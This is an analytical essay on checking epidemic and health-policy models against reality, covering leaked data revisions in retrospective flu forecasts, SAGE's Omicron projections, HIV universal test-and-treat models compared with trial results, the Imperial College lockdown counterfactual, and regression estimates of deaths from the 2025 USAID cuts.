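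All of this took place after the season was over, using data as they stood on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so the numbers available in May were better than those the human teams had worked from. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much the last available count had later changed:

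| Later change in the last available count | Share of forecasts | Google's error relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the count had hardly been revised, the two were equally accurate. Google's advantage was largest in the places and weeks where the human teams had started from a badly wrong number. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week produced 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leaked information explains virtually all of the 11% improvement. Judging by the middle rows of the table, a small gain might remain, but when they sorted the forecasts by the absolute size of the revision instead, the gain was only about 2% in the half with the smallest revisions.

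Google then entered a revised version in the live contests for the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk report that its AI-written programs beat the human teams, topping the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. Because it submitted forecasts in real time, it had no access to later corrections to the data. The revised version combined several programs, whereas the original used only one, so part of its success may come from the same averaging that has made ensembles reliable since the start. Bracher and Funk also caution that rankings can shift considerably from one season to the next.

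### Britain's Omicron scenarios

Governments also ask what would happen under a given policy, and the answers rarely get the scrutiny that hubs give to forecasts. In *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell examine two occasions in 2021 when SAGE published scenario projections and the government then adopted the policy assumed in one of them. Hellewell had worked in the modelling team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

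The earlier occasion was July 2021, when England was about to lift most of its restrictions. SAGE expected the number of infections to stay extremely high for the rest of the summer. The seven-day average of daily cases had just peaked at 44,876, and it then fell to around 30,000, where it stayed from August to November. That is arguably still very high, so SAGE was not clearly wrong. Its projections of hospital admissions at the peak ranged from 100 to 10,000 a day. The actual peak of around 1,000 was within that range, but the range was too wide to be of much use to anyone deciding how many beds to prepare. In the weeks just before and after the reopening, the range was narrow, and actual admissions were above the top of it.

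SAGE's Omicron projections of December 2021 were clearly too high. SAGE projected that deaths in England would peak at between 600 and 6,000 a day if the existing light restrictions stayed in place. The government kept the restrictions unchanged, and deaths peaked at a seven-day average of 202, about a third of the lowest projection.

Streicher and colleagues argue that simple arithmetic would have shown that the upper figure of 6,000 deaths a day was implausible. SAGE's upper limit for hospital admissions was 10,000 a day, so 6,000 deaths would mean that about 60% of patients died. In earlier waves, deaths had amounted to 43% of admissions, then 32% with the Alpha variant and 16% with Delta, as treatment improved and people gained immunity. If Omicron had been as dangerous to hospital patients as Delta, 10,000 admissions a day would have led to about 1,600 deaths. The actual share was 10%.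 At that rate, 202 deaths correspond to about 2,000 admissions a day, so the high projections for admissions were also far too high.

Omicron had already peaked in South Africa, where it seemed milder. At the time, Streicher and colleagues took the peak in deaths in Gauteng, the country's most populous province, and multiplied it by 2.4 to allow for unrecorded deaths. This gave a worst case for the UK of 350 deaths a day, or about 295 for England. SAGE had noted the shorter hospital stays in South Africa but did not know whether Britain would see the same, because the two populations differed in age, past infection and vaccination.

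SAGE's caution was reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving the South African evidence out of the range altogether. The simple estimate's success is also less impressive than it looks, because Streicher and colleagues are judging their own forecast, on one wave, when another country happened to be a few weeks ahead. In July 2021 they could find no such comparison. They are right in their broader recommendation to run simple descriptive models alongside mechanistic ones and explain any large disagreement. In December SAGE relied on two mechanistic models, both from British universities. South Africa's own modelling group, with far less money, used several methods and did better on Omicron.

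Much of the public anger that followed was about the advisers' choice of scenarios, which critics said were mainly those bad enough to call for new restrictions. The choice has a practical reason, since a minister who will do nothing about a mild variant doesn't need a detailed projection of one. But the minister does need to know how likely the mild outcome is, and a range that starts at 600 deaths a day makes it look impossible. Some defenders said the figures represented worst cases. Streicher and colleagues reply that the likely outcome should then have been within the range, or SAGE should have pointed out that it wasn't.

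They also argue that once the government left the restrictions unchanged, the projection became a forecast. That is right about the restrictions, but the projection also depended on assumptions about how severe Omicron was and how careful people would be, which could still be wrong. A scenario can therefore fail because its stated conditions didn't come about, or because the model would have been wrong even if they had. Evaluators of the US Scenario Modeling Hub, in which several teams project the same set of scenarios, scored these two sources of error separately.

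A modelling team can check whether a projection missed because of its inputs or its model by rerunning the old model with the real values. If the rerun matches events, the inputs were at fault. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the model. Rice and colleagues did roughly this with the program behind Report 9, and found that it matched the first wave once they raised R0 and started the epidemic earlier. According to Streicher and colleagues, SAGE did not routinely check its models this way, although it kept using them for each new wave.

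CDC publishes evaluations of its yearly winter outlook, which draws on scenario modelling and expert opinion. *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes the outlook as a set of possible scenarios, not a forecast. For 2025–26, the overall peak was within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected (*2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*). An outlook that is right about the total but wrong about individual diseases is some help to a hospital planning beds, but much less to a health department deciding which vaccine to promote.

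### Why accurate forecasts don't validate a model for choosing policy

A model can forecast well and be useless for policy. The baseline, which repeats last week's number, beat about two thirds of the models at forecasting cases in American states, but it can't represent a school closure.

The same problem affects models that do represent transmission. The previous section gave two explanations of a slowing epidemic, one with no variation between people and one in which people vary widely in their contacts, so that immunity accounts for more of the slowdown. Both versions predict almost the same decline for the next month, so a forecast hub would give them almost the same score, and forecasts made during the lockdown could not show which version to believe. But if the government relaxed its rules and transmission returned to half its normal level, each case would infect 1.4 others in the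 first version, starting a new wave, and about one other in the second, keeping the epidemic level.

Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*. A forecast extends current trends under the model's assumptions, and it can be accurate even if those assumptions are wrong. To predict the effect of a new intervention, the model also needs an assumption about how people will respond, which the data may never have tested.

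Forecasting systems tend to perform poorly when policy changes. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, used language models to estimate how French people would change their contacts in the autumn of 2020, and fed the estimates into a transmission model. Over 13 weekly forecasts of hospital admissions, the average WIS was 1,298, against 2,443 for the same transmission model with contacts estimated from mobility data. The language models had probably learned from accounts of the pandemic written years later, which may have helped them. Even so, the worst errors came in two October forecasts that covered the start of France's second lockdown, because the system assumed the rules would not change.

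In *SL-BiLEM*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after a change in policy. The error of neural-network models rose by 1,142% after the change, while the error of their own model, which has separate terms for policy, news coverage and people's compliance, rose by 53%. This is some evidence that representing the causes of transmission helps when conditions change, even if it helps little when they don't. But Wang and colleagues had to use artificial epidemics to test whether the model could estimate the effect of a different policy, because they knew the true effect only in those epidemics.

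Bad short-term forecasts remain a good reason to doubt a model, as they were with IHME's first model. Streicher and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic model should at least match a simple descriptive one on past data before anyone relies on it. A model that passes this test may still be wrong about the effect of a lockdown or a vaccine. To check that, researchers need to compare places that adopted the policy with similar places that did not, which they can seldom do during an epidemic.

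## HIV universal test and treat: model projections tested in randomised trials

HIV spreads slowly enough for researchers to compare model projections with trial results while the epidemic continues. Universal test and treat is a policy of testing every adult once a year and immediately treating everyone who has the virus. In 2009 a team at WHO projected that it could nearly eliminate HIV transmission within about ten years, even in a country as badly affected as South Africa. Four research groups then randomly assigned African communities to some version of the policy or to a comparison group, and counted new infections.

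HIV gradually destroys immune cells called CD4 cells. At the time, guidelines typically reserved antiretroviral drugs for people whose CD4 count had fallen below 350 per microlitre of blood or even lower, which takes years. The drugs reduce the amount of virus in the body, so a treated person is less likely to infect others. The WHO team wanted to know what would happen if treatment began years earlier.

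### The 2009 model

Granich, Gilks and colleagues (2009), in *Universal voluntary HIV testing with immediate antiretroviral therapy*, used two models. One simulated a single infected person and counted how many others that person infected. The other was a compartmental model of the South African epidemic, with four stages of infection and four matching stages of treatment. Their main assumptions were:

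| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Testing | All adults accept a test once a year on average, and the programme reaches 90% coverage by 2016 |
| Treatment | People start as soon as they test positive; about 8% refuse or drop out early, and 1.5% a year stop later |
| Infectiousness on treatment | Falls to 1% of its previous level |
| Infectiousness soon after infection | Ten times the usual level for two months (in the single-person model only) |
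| Mixing | Homogeneous, with no sexes or age groups, though transmission weakens as HIV becomes more common, to allow for differences in sexual behaviour |
| Other prevention, such as circumcision and condoms | Cuts transmission by 40% |

Early in South Africa's HIV epidemic, infections doubled every 1.25 years, and people survived for about 11 years without treatment. With these figures, the SIR formula gives an R0 of 7.1, and the team used 7. In the single-person model, yearly testing with treatment at a CD4 count of 350 lowered R0 to 3. Only yearly testing with immediate treatment brought it below 1.

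A rough calculation from the team's figures shows that testing and treatment alone would only just bring the number of people each infected person infects below 1. An untreated person infects about 0.8 others in the first two months, 4.9 in the long middle period and 1.3 in the final phase of the illness. If everyone is tested exactly once a year and those who test positive start treatment the same day, each infected person still infects about 0.95 others, mostly in the first two months, before the test. The figure is 1.5 if treatment cuts infectiousness by 90% instead of 99%, and about 1.6 if treatment works as assumed but one person in ten never starts it. The other prevention measures would bring either figure below 1, but would not be enough if both problems occurred together.

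In the compartmental model, new infections fell below one per 1,000 adults a year, the study's threshold for elimination, by 2016, or within ten years of full implementation. Between 2008 and 2050, 3.9 million people would die of AIDS under universal test and treat, compared with 8.7 million if treatment began at a CD4 count of 350. The policy would cost almost three times as much in 2015 but less each year after about 2030, because fewer people would need drugs.

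Granich and colleagues called the strategy theoretical. They wrote that they needed much better data on uptake, adherence, behaviour and infectiousness during treatment, and suggested a trial.

### Objections and a comparison of twelve models

Some critics objected to the policy itself. Geoffrey Garnett, who wrote a commentary on the paper, told Medical News Today that partial success would concentrate infection among people at high risk, with "an increased danger of stigma and coercion". In a letter to *The Lancet*, Jaffe, Smith and Hope pointed out that doctors are supposed to act in the patient's best interest, but this policy would treat people partly to benefit others.

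Others doubted the assumptions. Wagner and Blower ran the same model with what they considered more realistic uptake of treatment and concluded that elimination was impossible. Dodd and colleagues found that whether elimination was possible depended on who has sex with whom. Bacaër and colleagues, however, thought that less frequent testing might be enough, because South Africans were using condoms more. Granich, Crowley and colleagues (2010), in *Highly active antiretroviral treatment for the prevention of HIV transmission*, defended the model with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. The remark is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether this model could be used to answer this question.

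In *HIV Treatment as Prevention*, Eaton, Johnson and colleagues (2012) examined how much the choice of model mattered. Twelve groups, including the WHO team, ran the same treatment programmes through their own models of South Africa. In one programme, 80% of people with HIV started treatment about a year after their CD4 count fell below 350, and 85% were still on it three years later. After eight years, the models put new infections 35% to 54% lower than with no treatment, and after 38 years, 32% to 74% lower.

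The models therefore agreed fairly well about the near future but disagreed about elimination. Even assuming that 95% of people with HIV had access to immediate treatment and 95% stayed on it for three years, only three of nine models projected fewer than one new infection per 1,000 people a year by 2050. The WHO model narrowly missed this target, at 1.3 per 1,000, because the comparison left out the 40% cut from other prevention.

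Eaton and colleagues could not explain most of the disagreement between the models. Differences in how the models represented infectiousness at each stage of the illness explained a modest part of it, and the results varied just as much when every model assumed perfect treatment.

The short-term agreement is reassuring, but it shows robustness only to the assumptions that differ between the models. Every group assumed that people would not change their sexual behaviour when treatment became available, and that everyone eligible was equally likely to get it. Nearly all of them took estimates of early infectiousness from studies based mainly on a few couples in Rakai, Uganda. Eaton and colleagues noted that all the models could be wrong if they all leave out something important.

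### Four trials

In a trial reported in 2011 among couples in which one partner had HIV, early treatment cut transmission to the other partner by 96%. The community trials tested whether early treatment would also reduce transmission in whole populations, where some people with HIV are undiagnosed.

The trials differed most in what the control communities received. TasP ran from 2012 to 2016 in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, where 30% of adults had HIV. According to *Costs and economies of scale in repeated home-based HIV counselling and testing*, staff offered home tests in every area, so only the rules for starting treatment differed. SEARCH, in Uganda and Kenya, tested about 90% of residents in both groups at the start, then repeated the tests every year in the intervention communities.

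The control communities in Ya Tsie (Botswana) and PopART (Zambia and South Africa) received ordinary care without mass testing. In PopART's two intervention arms, A and B, health workers visited every household once a year to offer HIV tests, help people get treatment, and promote condoms and circumcision. Arm A offered treatment immediately to everyone with HIV, arm B followed national guidelines on when to start, and arm C was the control.

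The TasP results come from *Universal Test and Treat and the HIV epidemic in rural South Africa* (Iwuji, Orne-Gliemann and colleagues, 2018); the SEARCH results from *HIV Testing and Treatment with the Use of a Community Health Approach* (Havlir, Balzer and colleagues, 2019); the Ya Tsie results from *Universal Testing, Expanded Treatment, and Incidence of HIV Infection in Botswana* (Makhema, Wirth and colleagues); and the PopART results from *Impact of a universal testing and treatment intervention on HIV incidence* (Hayes, Donnell and colleagues, 2019). A person's virus is suppressed when treatment keeps it at a very low level in the blood.

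| Trial | Size | People with HIV whose virus was suppressed late in the trial (intervention / control) | New infections compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasP | 22 areas, about 28,000 adults | 46% / 45% | 7% lower, not statistically significant |
| SEARCH | 32 communities, 150,395 residents aged 15 or over | 79% / 68% | 5% lower (95% interval: 23% lower to 17% higher) |
| Ya Tsie | 30 communities, 8,974 HIV-negative people followed | 88% / 83% | 31% lower, borderline significance (p = 0.09) |
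| PopART, arm A | 21 communities in all three arms, 48,301 people enrolled | 72% / 60% | 7% lower (26% lower to 18% higher) |
| PopART, arm B | As above | 68% / 60% | 30% lower (45% lower to 12% lower) |

TasP did not test the model's main claim. Many people who tested positive never went to a clinic, and viral suppression rose by about 20 percentage points in both groups. The trial team's review, *Opportunities and Challenges in HIV Treatment as Prevention Research*, concludes that the trial "did not—and could not—demonstrate a reduction", because the offer of immediate treatment had not increased the number of people on treatment.

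SEARCH had a similar problem, since its control communities received the first round of testing and then expanded treatment quickly. New infections in the intervention communities fell by 32% between the first and third years, but the trial had no yearly counts for the control group, so it can't show how much of this fall would have happened anyway. The result for deaths is clearer. Among people who had HIV at the start, deaths from illness were 23% lower in the intervention communities than in the control communities.

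Researchers in the Ya Tsie trial recorded only 57 new infections in the intervention villages and 90 in the control villages. The gap is plausible, but a few more or fewer infections would have changed it noticeably. Both Ya Tsie and SEARCH were designed to detect a 40% reduction. Models had encouraged researchers to expect large effects, so the trials were too small to measure moderate ones well.

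Together, the trials suggest that finding people with HIV and getting them to a clinic matter more than removing the CD4 limit for starting treatment. The clearest reductions in new infections came in the two trials whose control communities had no mass testing.

### PopART's projection and its result

PopART is the best test of a model here because its team published a projection before the trial had produced any results. Cori, Ayles and colleagues (2014), in *HPTN 071 (PopART)*, used a compartmental model with three levels of sexual risk. They assumed, more cautiously than the WHO team, that treatment cut infectiousness by 90%, that about 70% of untreated people started treatment in each yearly round, and that 5% of sexual partnerships were with people from outside the community.

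They projected that over three years new infections would be about 61% lower in arm A than in arm C, and 25% lower in arm B. The trial measured infections only from the end of the first year, so the projections for the second and third years are the better comparison:

| | Projected reduction, years two and three | Measured reduction, months 12 to 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 65–68% | 7% |
| Arm B | 27–29% | 30% |
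| Arms A and B combined | | 19% (95% interval: 1% to 34%) |

The model's projection was close to the result in arm B and far off in arm A, but the trial never tested the 65–68% projection under its stated conditions. The model assumed that clinics in arms B and C would treat only people with CD4 counts below 350. The countries raised this limit to 500 in 2014 and dropped it in 2016, after WHO had recommended treatment for everyone with HIV. Arms A and B therefore received almost the same package for most of the period over which the effect was measured, and ended with almost the same share of people with HIV on treatment, 81% and 80%. The close match for arm B was partly luck, because a correct model would have projected similar effects in both arms under those conditions.

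This makes it harder to explain why infections fell so much less in arm A. Hayes and colleagues considered several explanations. Until 2016, patients in arm A had to sign a research consent form to start treatment early, which might have discouraged them, but coverage was no lower than in arm B. People might have taken more sexual risks once treatment was available, but survey answers did not suggest this. The communities might have differed in ways that the matching did not account for, or the gap might be due to chance, since each arm had only seven communities.

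Chance alone does not easily explain the gap between the two packages. Judging by the width of the trial's confidence intervals, two equally effective packages would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. However, this figure overstates the evidence against chance, because the comparison was chosen for being surprising after the results were known.

The data on viral suppression don't show clearly which arm's result was unexpected. The 60% for arm C is an average across communities, and it is pulled down by one small community where only 12 of 41 participants with HIV had suppressed virus. Pooling all participants gives 71% in arm A, 70% in arm B and 68% in arm C. If only people with unsuppressed virus infect others, the pooled figures imply about 10% fewer infections in arm A and 6% fewer in arm B than in arm C. By that calculation, the result in arm A was roughly as expected,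 but the 30% fall in arm B was not. The community averages imply falls of 29% and 18%. Neither calculation is reliable, partly because research staff also offered tests to participants in arm C every year, so their care may have been better than their neighbours'.

The reduction of about 20% in the combined arms is probably the best estimate of the package's effect, although Hayes and colleagues decided to combine the arms only after seeing the results.

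### Assumptions that held and assumptions that failed

The central biological assumption held. Besides the trial in couples, the PARTNER study found that people with suppressed virus did not pass HIV on through sex. Ten controlled studies in the South African district where TasP took place also linked wider treatment to fewer new infections among couples, households and communities. But the WHO model applied the 99% reduction to everyone on treatment, including people whose virus was not suppressed. In PopART, 86–91% of those who said they were taking the drugs had suppressed virus. Cori and colleagues assumed a 90% reduction, which was more realistic for treated people as a group. In the rough calculation above, using 90% instead of 99% was enough on its own to prevent elimination.

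Some of the critics' doubts turned out to be wrong. *What do the Universal Test and Treat trials tell us* (Havlir, Lockman and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by the four trial teams, reports that more than 90% of people with HIV knew their status by the end of every trial. Critics had expected people who felt well to stop taking the drugs, but at least 87% of those on treatment had suppressed virus. *No effect of test and treat on sexual behaviours at population level* reports that TasP found no change in sexual behaviour across the population. The ethical objection also lost much of its force in 2015, before any of the four community trials had reported, when WHO recommended immediate treatment because two large trials had shown that it benefits the patients themselves.

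Treatment did not reach all groups equally, contrary to the modelling assumption. By the end of PopART, about 75% of men with HIV in arm A were on treatment, compared with 85% of women. In SEARCH's intervention communities, 55% of people aged 15 to 24 with HIV had suppressed virus, compared with 79% overall. In PopART's arm B, infections fell by 42% among people aged 25 and over but by only 8% among younger adults.

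Such gaps matter most if the people a programme misses are the most likely to infect others. Suppose one fifth of people with HIV cause half of all transmission, and treated people cause none. If a programme treats 80% of every group, 20% of transmission remains. If it treats 40% of that fifth and 90% of the rest, overall coverage is still 80%, but 35% of transmission remains. A model with homogeneous mixing would predict the same transmission in both cases.

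People also moved much more than the models allowed for. About 13% of PopART's participants left the study at each yearly visit, mostly because they had moved away, and in all four trials mobile people were less likely to have suppressed virus. Some people who stayed presumably caught HIV from partners elsewhere, whom the programme could not treat. Cori and colleagues had assumed that at most 10% of sexual contact was with outsiders.

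This last failure reflects a limit of the trials more than a flaw in the policy, because a national programme would treat partners in the next town as well. Valdano and Blower argued in *Universal Testing and Treatment for HIV Infection in Botswana* that migration could have substantially reduced treatment coverage in Ya Tsie, so expanding treatment nationwide might prevent more infections than the trial suggested. The trial team agreed about migration. Three years was also a short time to test a ten-year projection.

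### New infections where most people are on treatment

Even with high coverage, new infections have remained well above the WHO team's threshold of one per 1,000 people a year. In Ya Tsie's intervention villages, 88% of people with HIV had suppressed virus by the end, and new infections averaged 5.9 per 1,000 a year over the trial. In PopART's arm B, the rate was about 11 per 1,000. The joint review cites a projection that continuing PopART until 2030 would cut new infections by up to half, which would still leave the rate at several times the threshold.

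National incidence was also well above the WHO model's projection. *Impact of universal testing and treatment on sexual risk behaviour* gives 2019 estimates of 6.9 new HIV infections per 1,000 people aged 15 to 49 in South Africa and 6.0 in Zambia. The model had projected that incidence in a country like South Africa would fall below 1 per 1,000 by 2016, but only if the country tested all adults yearly and had reached 90% coverage by then. South Africa began offering treatment to everyone with HIV only in late 2016, so these figures don't show that the model was wrong about the full policy.

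Worldwide, 1.5 million people caught HIV in 2020, three times the United Nations target for that year, according to *Projected outcomes of universal testing and treatment in a generalised HIV epidemic*. All these estimates predate the 2025 aid cuts, which threatened the testing and treatment that had reduced infections.

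## Counting deaths that did not happen: lockdowns in 2020 and aid cuts in 2025

The HIV trials had comparison communities, so researchers could count the infections that happened without the programme. Researchers can't observe a Europe where life went on as normal in March 2020, or a world where the United States kept its foreign aid agency. They have still estimated that European governments prevented millions of deaths in 2020 and that the American aid cuts of 2025 will cause millions.

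To estimate how a policy changed the number of deaths, researchers fit a model to what happened, including a term for the policy's effect. They then change only the policy, run the model again and subtract one death toll from the other. For Europe in 2020, the model gave about 130,000 deaths with the measures that were in place and more than three million without any. Only the first figure can be checked against death records.

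### From deaths back to infections

The European figure comes from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, a study by a team based mainly at Imperial College London. It covered 11 countries with 375 million people, up to 4 May 2020. Case counts depended on how much each country tested, so the team worked backwards from deaths, using three linked rules:

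New infections today = Re × (recent infections, weighted by how infectious those people are now)

Deaths today = infection fatality rate × (infections in past weeks, weighted by how long people take to die)

Re = R0 × exp(−the summed effects of the measures in force)

The computer tries many values for R0 and for the effects, and keeps those that produce death curves close to the reported ones.

The strong assumption is the third rule, that Re can change only on the day a government introduces one of five measures: isolating the sick, encouraging social distancing, banning public events, closing schools or ordering a lockdown. If people began staying at home a week earlier because they were frightened, the model has no term for it, and the resulting drop in Re shows up as the effect of a measure introduced around that time. The model also assumes that a measure cuts transmission by the same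 proportion in every country, except that the last measure in each country can have its own effect. The last measure was the lockdown in ten countries, while Sweden never had a lockdown.

The average estimates were 3.8 for R0 and 0.66 for Re by early May. Lockdown alone reduced transmission by an estimated 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%), and an estimated 3.2% to 4.0% of the population had caught the virus. The infection totals are the best supported part of the study, because a large antibody survey in Spain gave a very similar figure. Other researchers got nearly the same Re for France from hospital records and for Germany from case reports.

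The team's counterfactual kept Re at its starting value throughout and produced 3.1 million more deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million). A simple calculation comes close to this figure, as it does for Report 9's half million. With an R0 of 3.8, the final-size equation gives 97% of people infected, and at a fatality rate of about 1% that means 3.6 million deaths among 375 million people. The model's uncontrolled epidemic therefore infects nearly everybody by the middle of spring, with nobody changing their behaviour in response.

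Flaxman and colleagues called this scenario "illustrative only". They expected Re to fall even without government action, which would make the estimate of 3.1 million too high, while overwhelmed hospitals would make it too low. They also called the estimate plausible, because it hardly changed when they varied the time between infections and the time from illness to death. But none of these checks allowed for people becoming more careful on their own, so the narrow interval leaves out the main source of uncertainty.

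According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. That is about 1% of all Belgians, roughly the number who would have died if everyone had caught the virus.

The 3.1 million averted deaths are the total for all the measures together, plus anything else that lowered transmission in the same weeks, although people often attribute them to lockdown. Whether lockdown prevented most of these deaths is a separate question from whether government measures as a whole did.

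### Which measure did it?

In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues reran the original program. It estimated that banning public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% on average in the other ten countries, where it attributed most of the drop to lockdown. Sweden was the only country without a lockdown, so it would be a strange coincidence if event bans worked only there. Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the model assigns most of the drop to whichever measure came last.

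They tested this by changing the Swedish dates within reason. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either could count as the events ban. It closed universities and upper secondary schools but left schools for younger children open, which may or may not count as closing schools. Each choice made a different measure the last one introduced, and each time that measure had most of the estimated effect.

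Governments introduced all their measures between 2 and 29 March, often within days of each other. Because the delay between infection and death from COVID-19 varies widely, a sudden change in infections appears as a gradual change in deaths, and nobody can recover the exact day it happened. The effects of the individual measures are therefore not identifiable from deaths, much as the effects of immunity and caution were not in the herd immunity estimates. Soltesz and colleagues did not doubt that the measures together had reduced the spread.

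Gustafsson and Timpka (2021) wrote in a Swedish medical journal, in *Modellering av åtgärders effekter under pandemin kan ifrågasättas*, that Imperial's researchers had changed their assumptions so that lockdown would remain the most effective measure. An earlier version of the model let the effect of lockdown vary by country, but not the effect of the last measure introduced. Under that assumption, the model cannot explain why Swedish deaths fell.

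Flaxman and five colleagues answered in *Nature* that more data had revealed more differences between countries, so they had needed a more flexible model. They conceded that the model needed a large effect specific to Sweden, that they could have said so more explicitly, and that nobody can separate the effects of the measures using one country's data. But when they refitted the published model with one country left out at a time, they got consistent effects. Even in the simpler model that Soltesz and colleagues had used, lockdown had a 76% probability of being the most effective measure.

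They also tested the method on artificial epidemics. They kept the real dates of the measures, gave one measure an effect of about 59% and the rest about 5%, and added a hidden influence on transmission at a random date. The method identified the right measure, which is good evidence that it can find one large, sudden effect among closely spaced measures. But unlike that hidden influence, fear grew with the death counts in the days before each lockdown, because governments and citizens were reading the same news. Flaxman and colleagues accepted that their test did not rule out competing explanations.

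### Had transmission already fallen?

The Imperial team had a second model, which it used for the United States. In that model Re follows Google's data on visits to shops, workplaces and stations, with a weekly adjustment, so it can fall gradually and without any government order. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, ran both models on European deaths up to 5 May:

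| Country | Re the day before lockdown (measures model) | Re on the day of lockdown (measures model) | Re on the day of lockdown (mobility model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

Both models appeared to fit the daily deaths about equally well, but the mobility model did better on all three formal measures of fit. In four of the ten countries, the mobility model estimated that Re was below 1 when the lockdown began. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were "grossly exaggerated" and accused the Imperial team of publishing only the model whose results favoured lockdown.

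There is a strong case that the effect of lockdown was exaggerated, but the mobility model is not a reliable substitute. When Chin and colleagues added later data, up to 12 July, its estimate of Belgium's Re on the day of lockdown dropped from 4.83 to 1.43. The mobility figure for that day may also already include people staying at home because of the order. In a third model, which combined mobility with the measures, lockdown had no statistically significant effect with data up to May but did with data up to July.

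Even a modest reduction in transmission matters when Re is close to 1. If 6.5 days pass between one infection and the next, daily infections nearly double after six weeks at an Re of 1.1 but fall by 90% after six weeks at 0.7. A lockdown that started when transmission had already fallen substantially could still have saved many lives.

*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021) reconstructed British infections from deaths, and its conclusion conflicts with Flaxman's finding that infections grew until the eve of lockdown. Both analyses used the same delay from infection to death, so the delay can't explain the difference. The paper attributes the conflict to two features of Flaxman's model: Re cannot change after lockdown, and a statistical setting favours a few large drops in Re over several small ones.

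Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on Flaxman's study, objected that Re also falls by itself as people become immune. It does, but when 4% of people have been infected, Re falls by only 4% in a well-mixed population. Explaining an 80% drop this way would require enormous differences between people. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper opposed to lockdowns, cites a model with such differences that estimates 132,400 lives saved. Adding the deaths that occurred gives about 260,000 deaths across 11 countries by May if nothing had been done, while the United Kingdom alone eventually recorded almost 227,000 despite lockdowns and vaccines.

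Better comparisons came from the United States, where states acted at different times. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same weeks in places that had not, so any caution common to both cancels out. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (2023) found that methods without a comparison group tended to overestimate policy effects, because people were changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time. But if an order in one state also makes people in neighbouring states more cautious, the comparison will underestimate the order's effect.

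Sweden's epidemic came under control without a lockdown, so lockdown was not the only way to bring Re below 1. But Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of Swedes had caught the virus by 4 May, against 1.0% of Danes and 0.46% of Norwegians. Belgium and Spain, which had lockdowns, fared worse than Sweden. These comparisons are not a fair test, because governments with worse epidemics had more reason to impose strict rules. This is confounding, in which something else affects both the policy and the outcome, and *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (2024) lists it among the main obstacles to measuring what the rules achieved.

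The evidence on lockdowns is still thin. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, found 22 studies of national lockdown, 21 of them modelling studies, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The figure of 3.1 million is probably near an upper limit on the deaths that all the measures prevented in those weeks.

### Twenty-one years of American aid

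In January 2025 the Trump administration suspended most foreign aid, and in March it announced it was cancelling 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The most widely quoted estimate of the consequences is in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet* that July.

They ran a regression on 133 countries and every year from 2001 to 2021, comparing USAID spending per person with the death rate, adjusted for age. The method compares each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences such as climate drop out. They also controlled for things that change, including income, sanitation, piped water, and spending on health and education. The results for three bands of spending, compared with countries that received less than $1.97 per person, were:

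| USAID spending per person per year | Deaths at all ages | Deaths under five |
|---|---|---|
| $1.97 to $3.96 | 6% lower | 14% lower |
| $3.97 to $7.09 | 9% lower | 20% lower |
| $7.10 or more | 15% lower | 32% lower |

They then set the spending to zero in the fitted regression, kept everything else the same and got 91.8 million more deaths over the 21 years, including 30.4 million among children under five. The 95% interval of 85.7 to 98.3 million looks much too narrow, because the total should be nearly as uncertain as the effects it comes from, and the 15% in the table has an interval from 7% to 22%.

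The projection applies the same regression to future years. One scenario keeps spending at its 2023 level, and the other cuts it by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026. The average country in the top band received $20.45 per person. An 83% cut leaves $3.48, which moves the country to the lowest of the three bands and raises its projected death rate by 11%. The increase reaches 18% when aid ends. Across all countries, this gives 14.05 million extra deaths by 2030 (8.5 to 19.7 million), including 1.8 million in 2025 and about 2.5 million in 2026.

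This assumes that withdrawing aid causes as many deaths as giving it prevented, and causes them immediately. That is reasonable for HIV drugs, which people must keep taking, but much less so for a well or a school. It also assumes that nobody replaces the money.

### What else changed while aid was rising

Between 2001 and 2021, average USAID spending per person roughly doubled, and average child mortality in the 133 countries halved. Many other things improved over the same years, and their effects can appear in a regression as effects of aid. Suppose mortality falls by 1% a year everywhere for reasons unrelated to aid, and a country moves from the bottom band of aid spending to the top one in 2011. Its average death rate would be about 10% lower in the ten years after the move than in the ten years before. Comparing the country with itself would make aid appear to have reduced mortality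 by 10%, even though it had no effect.

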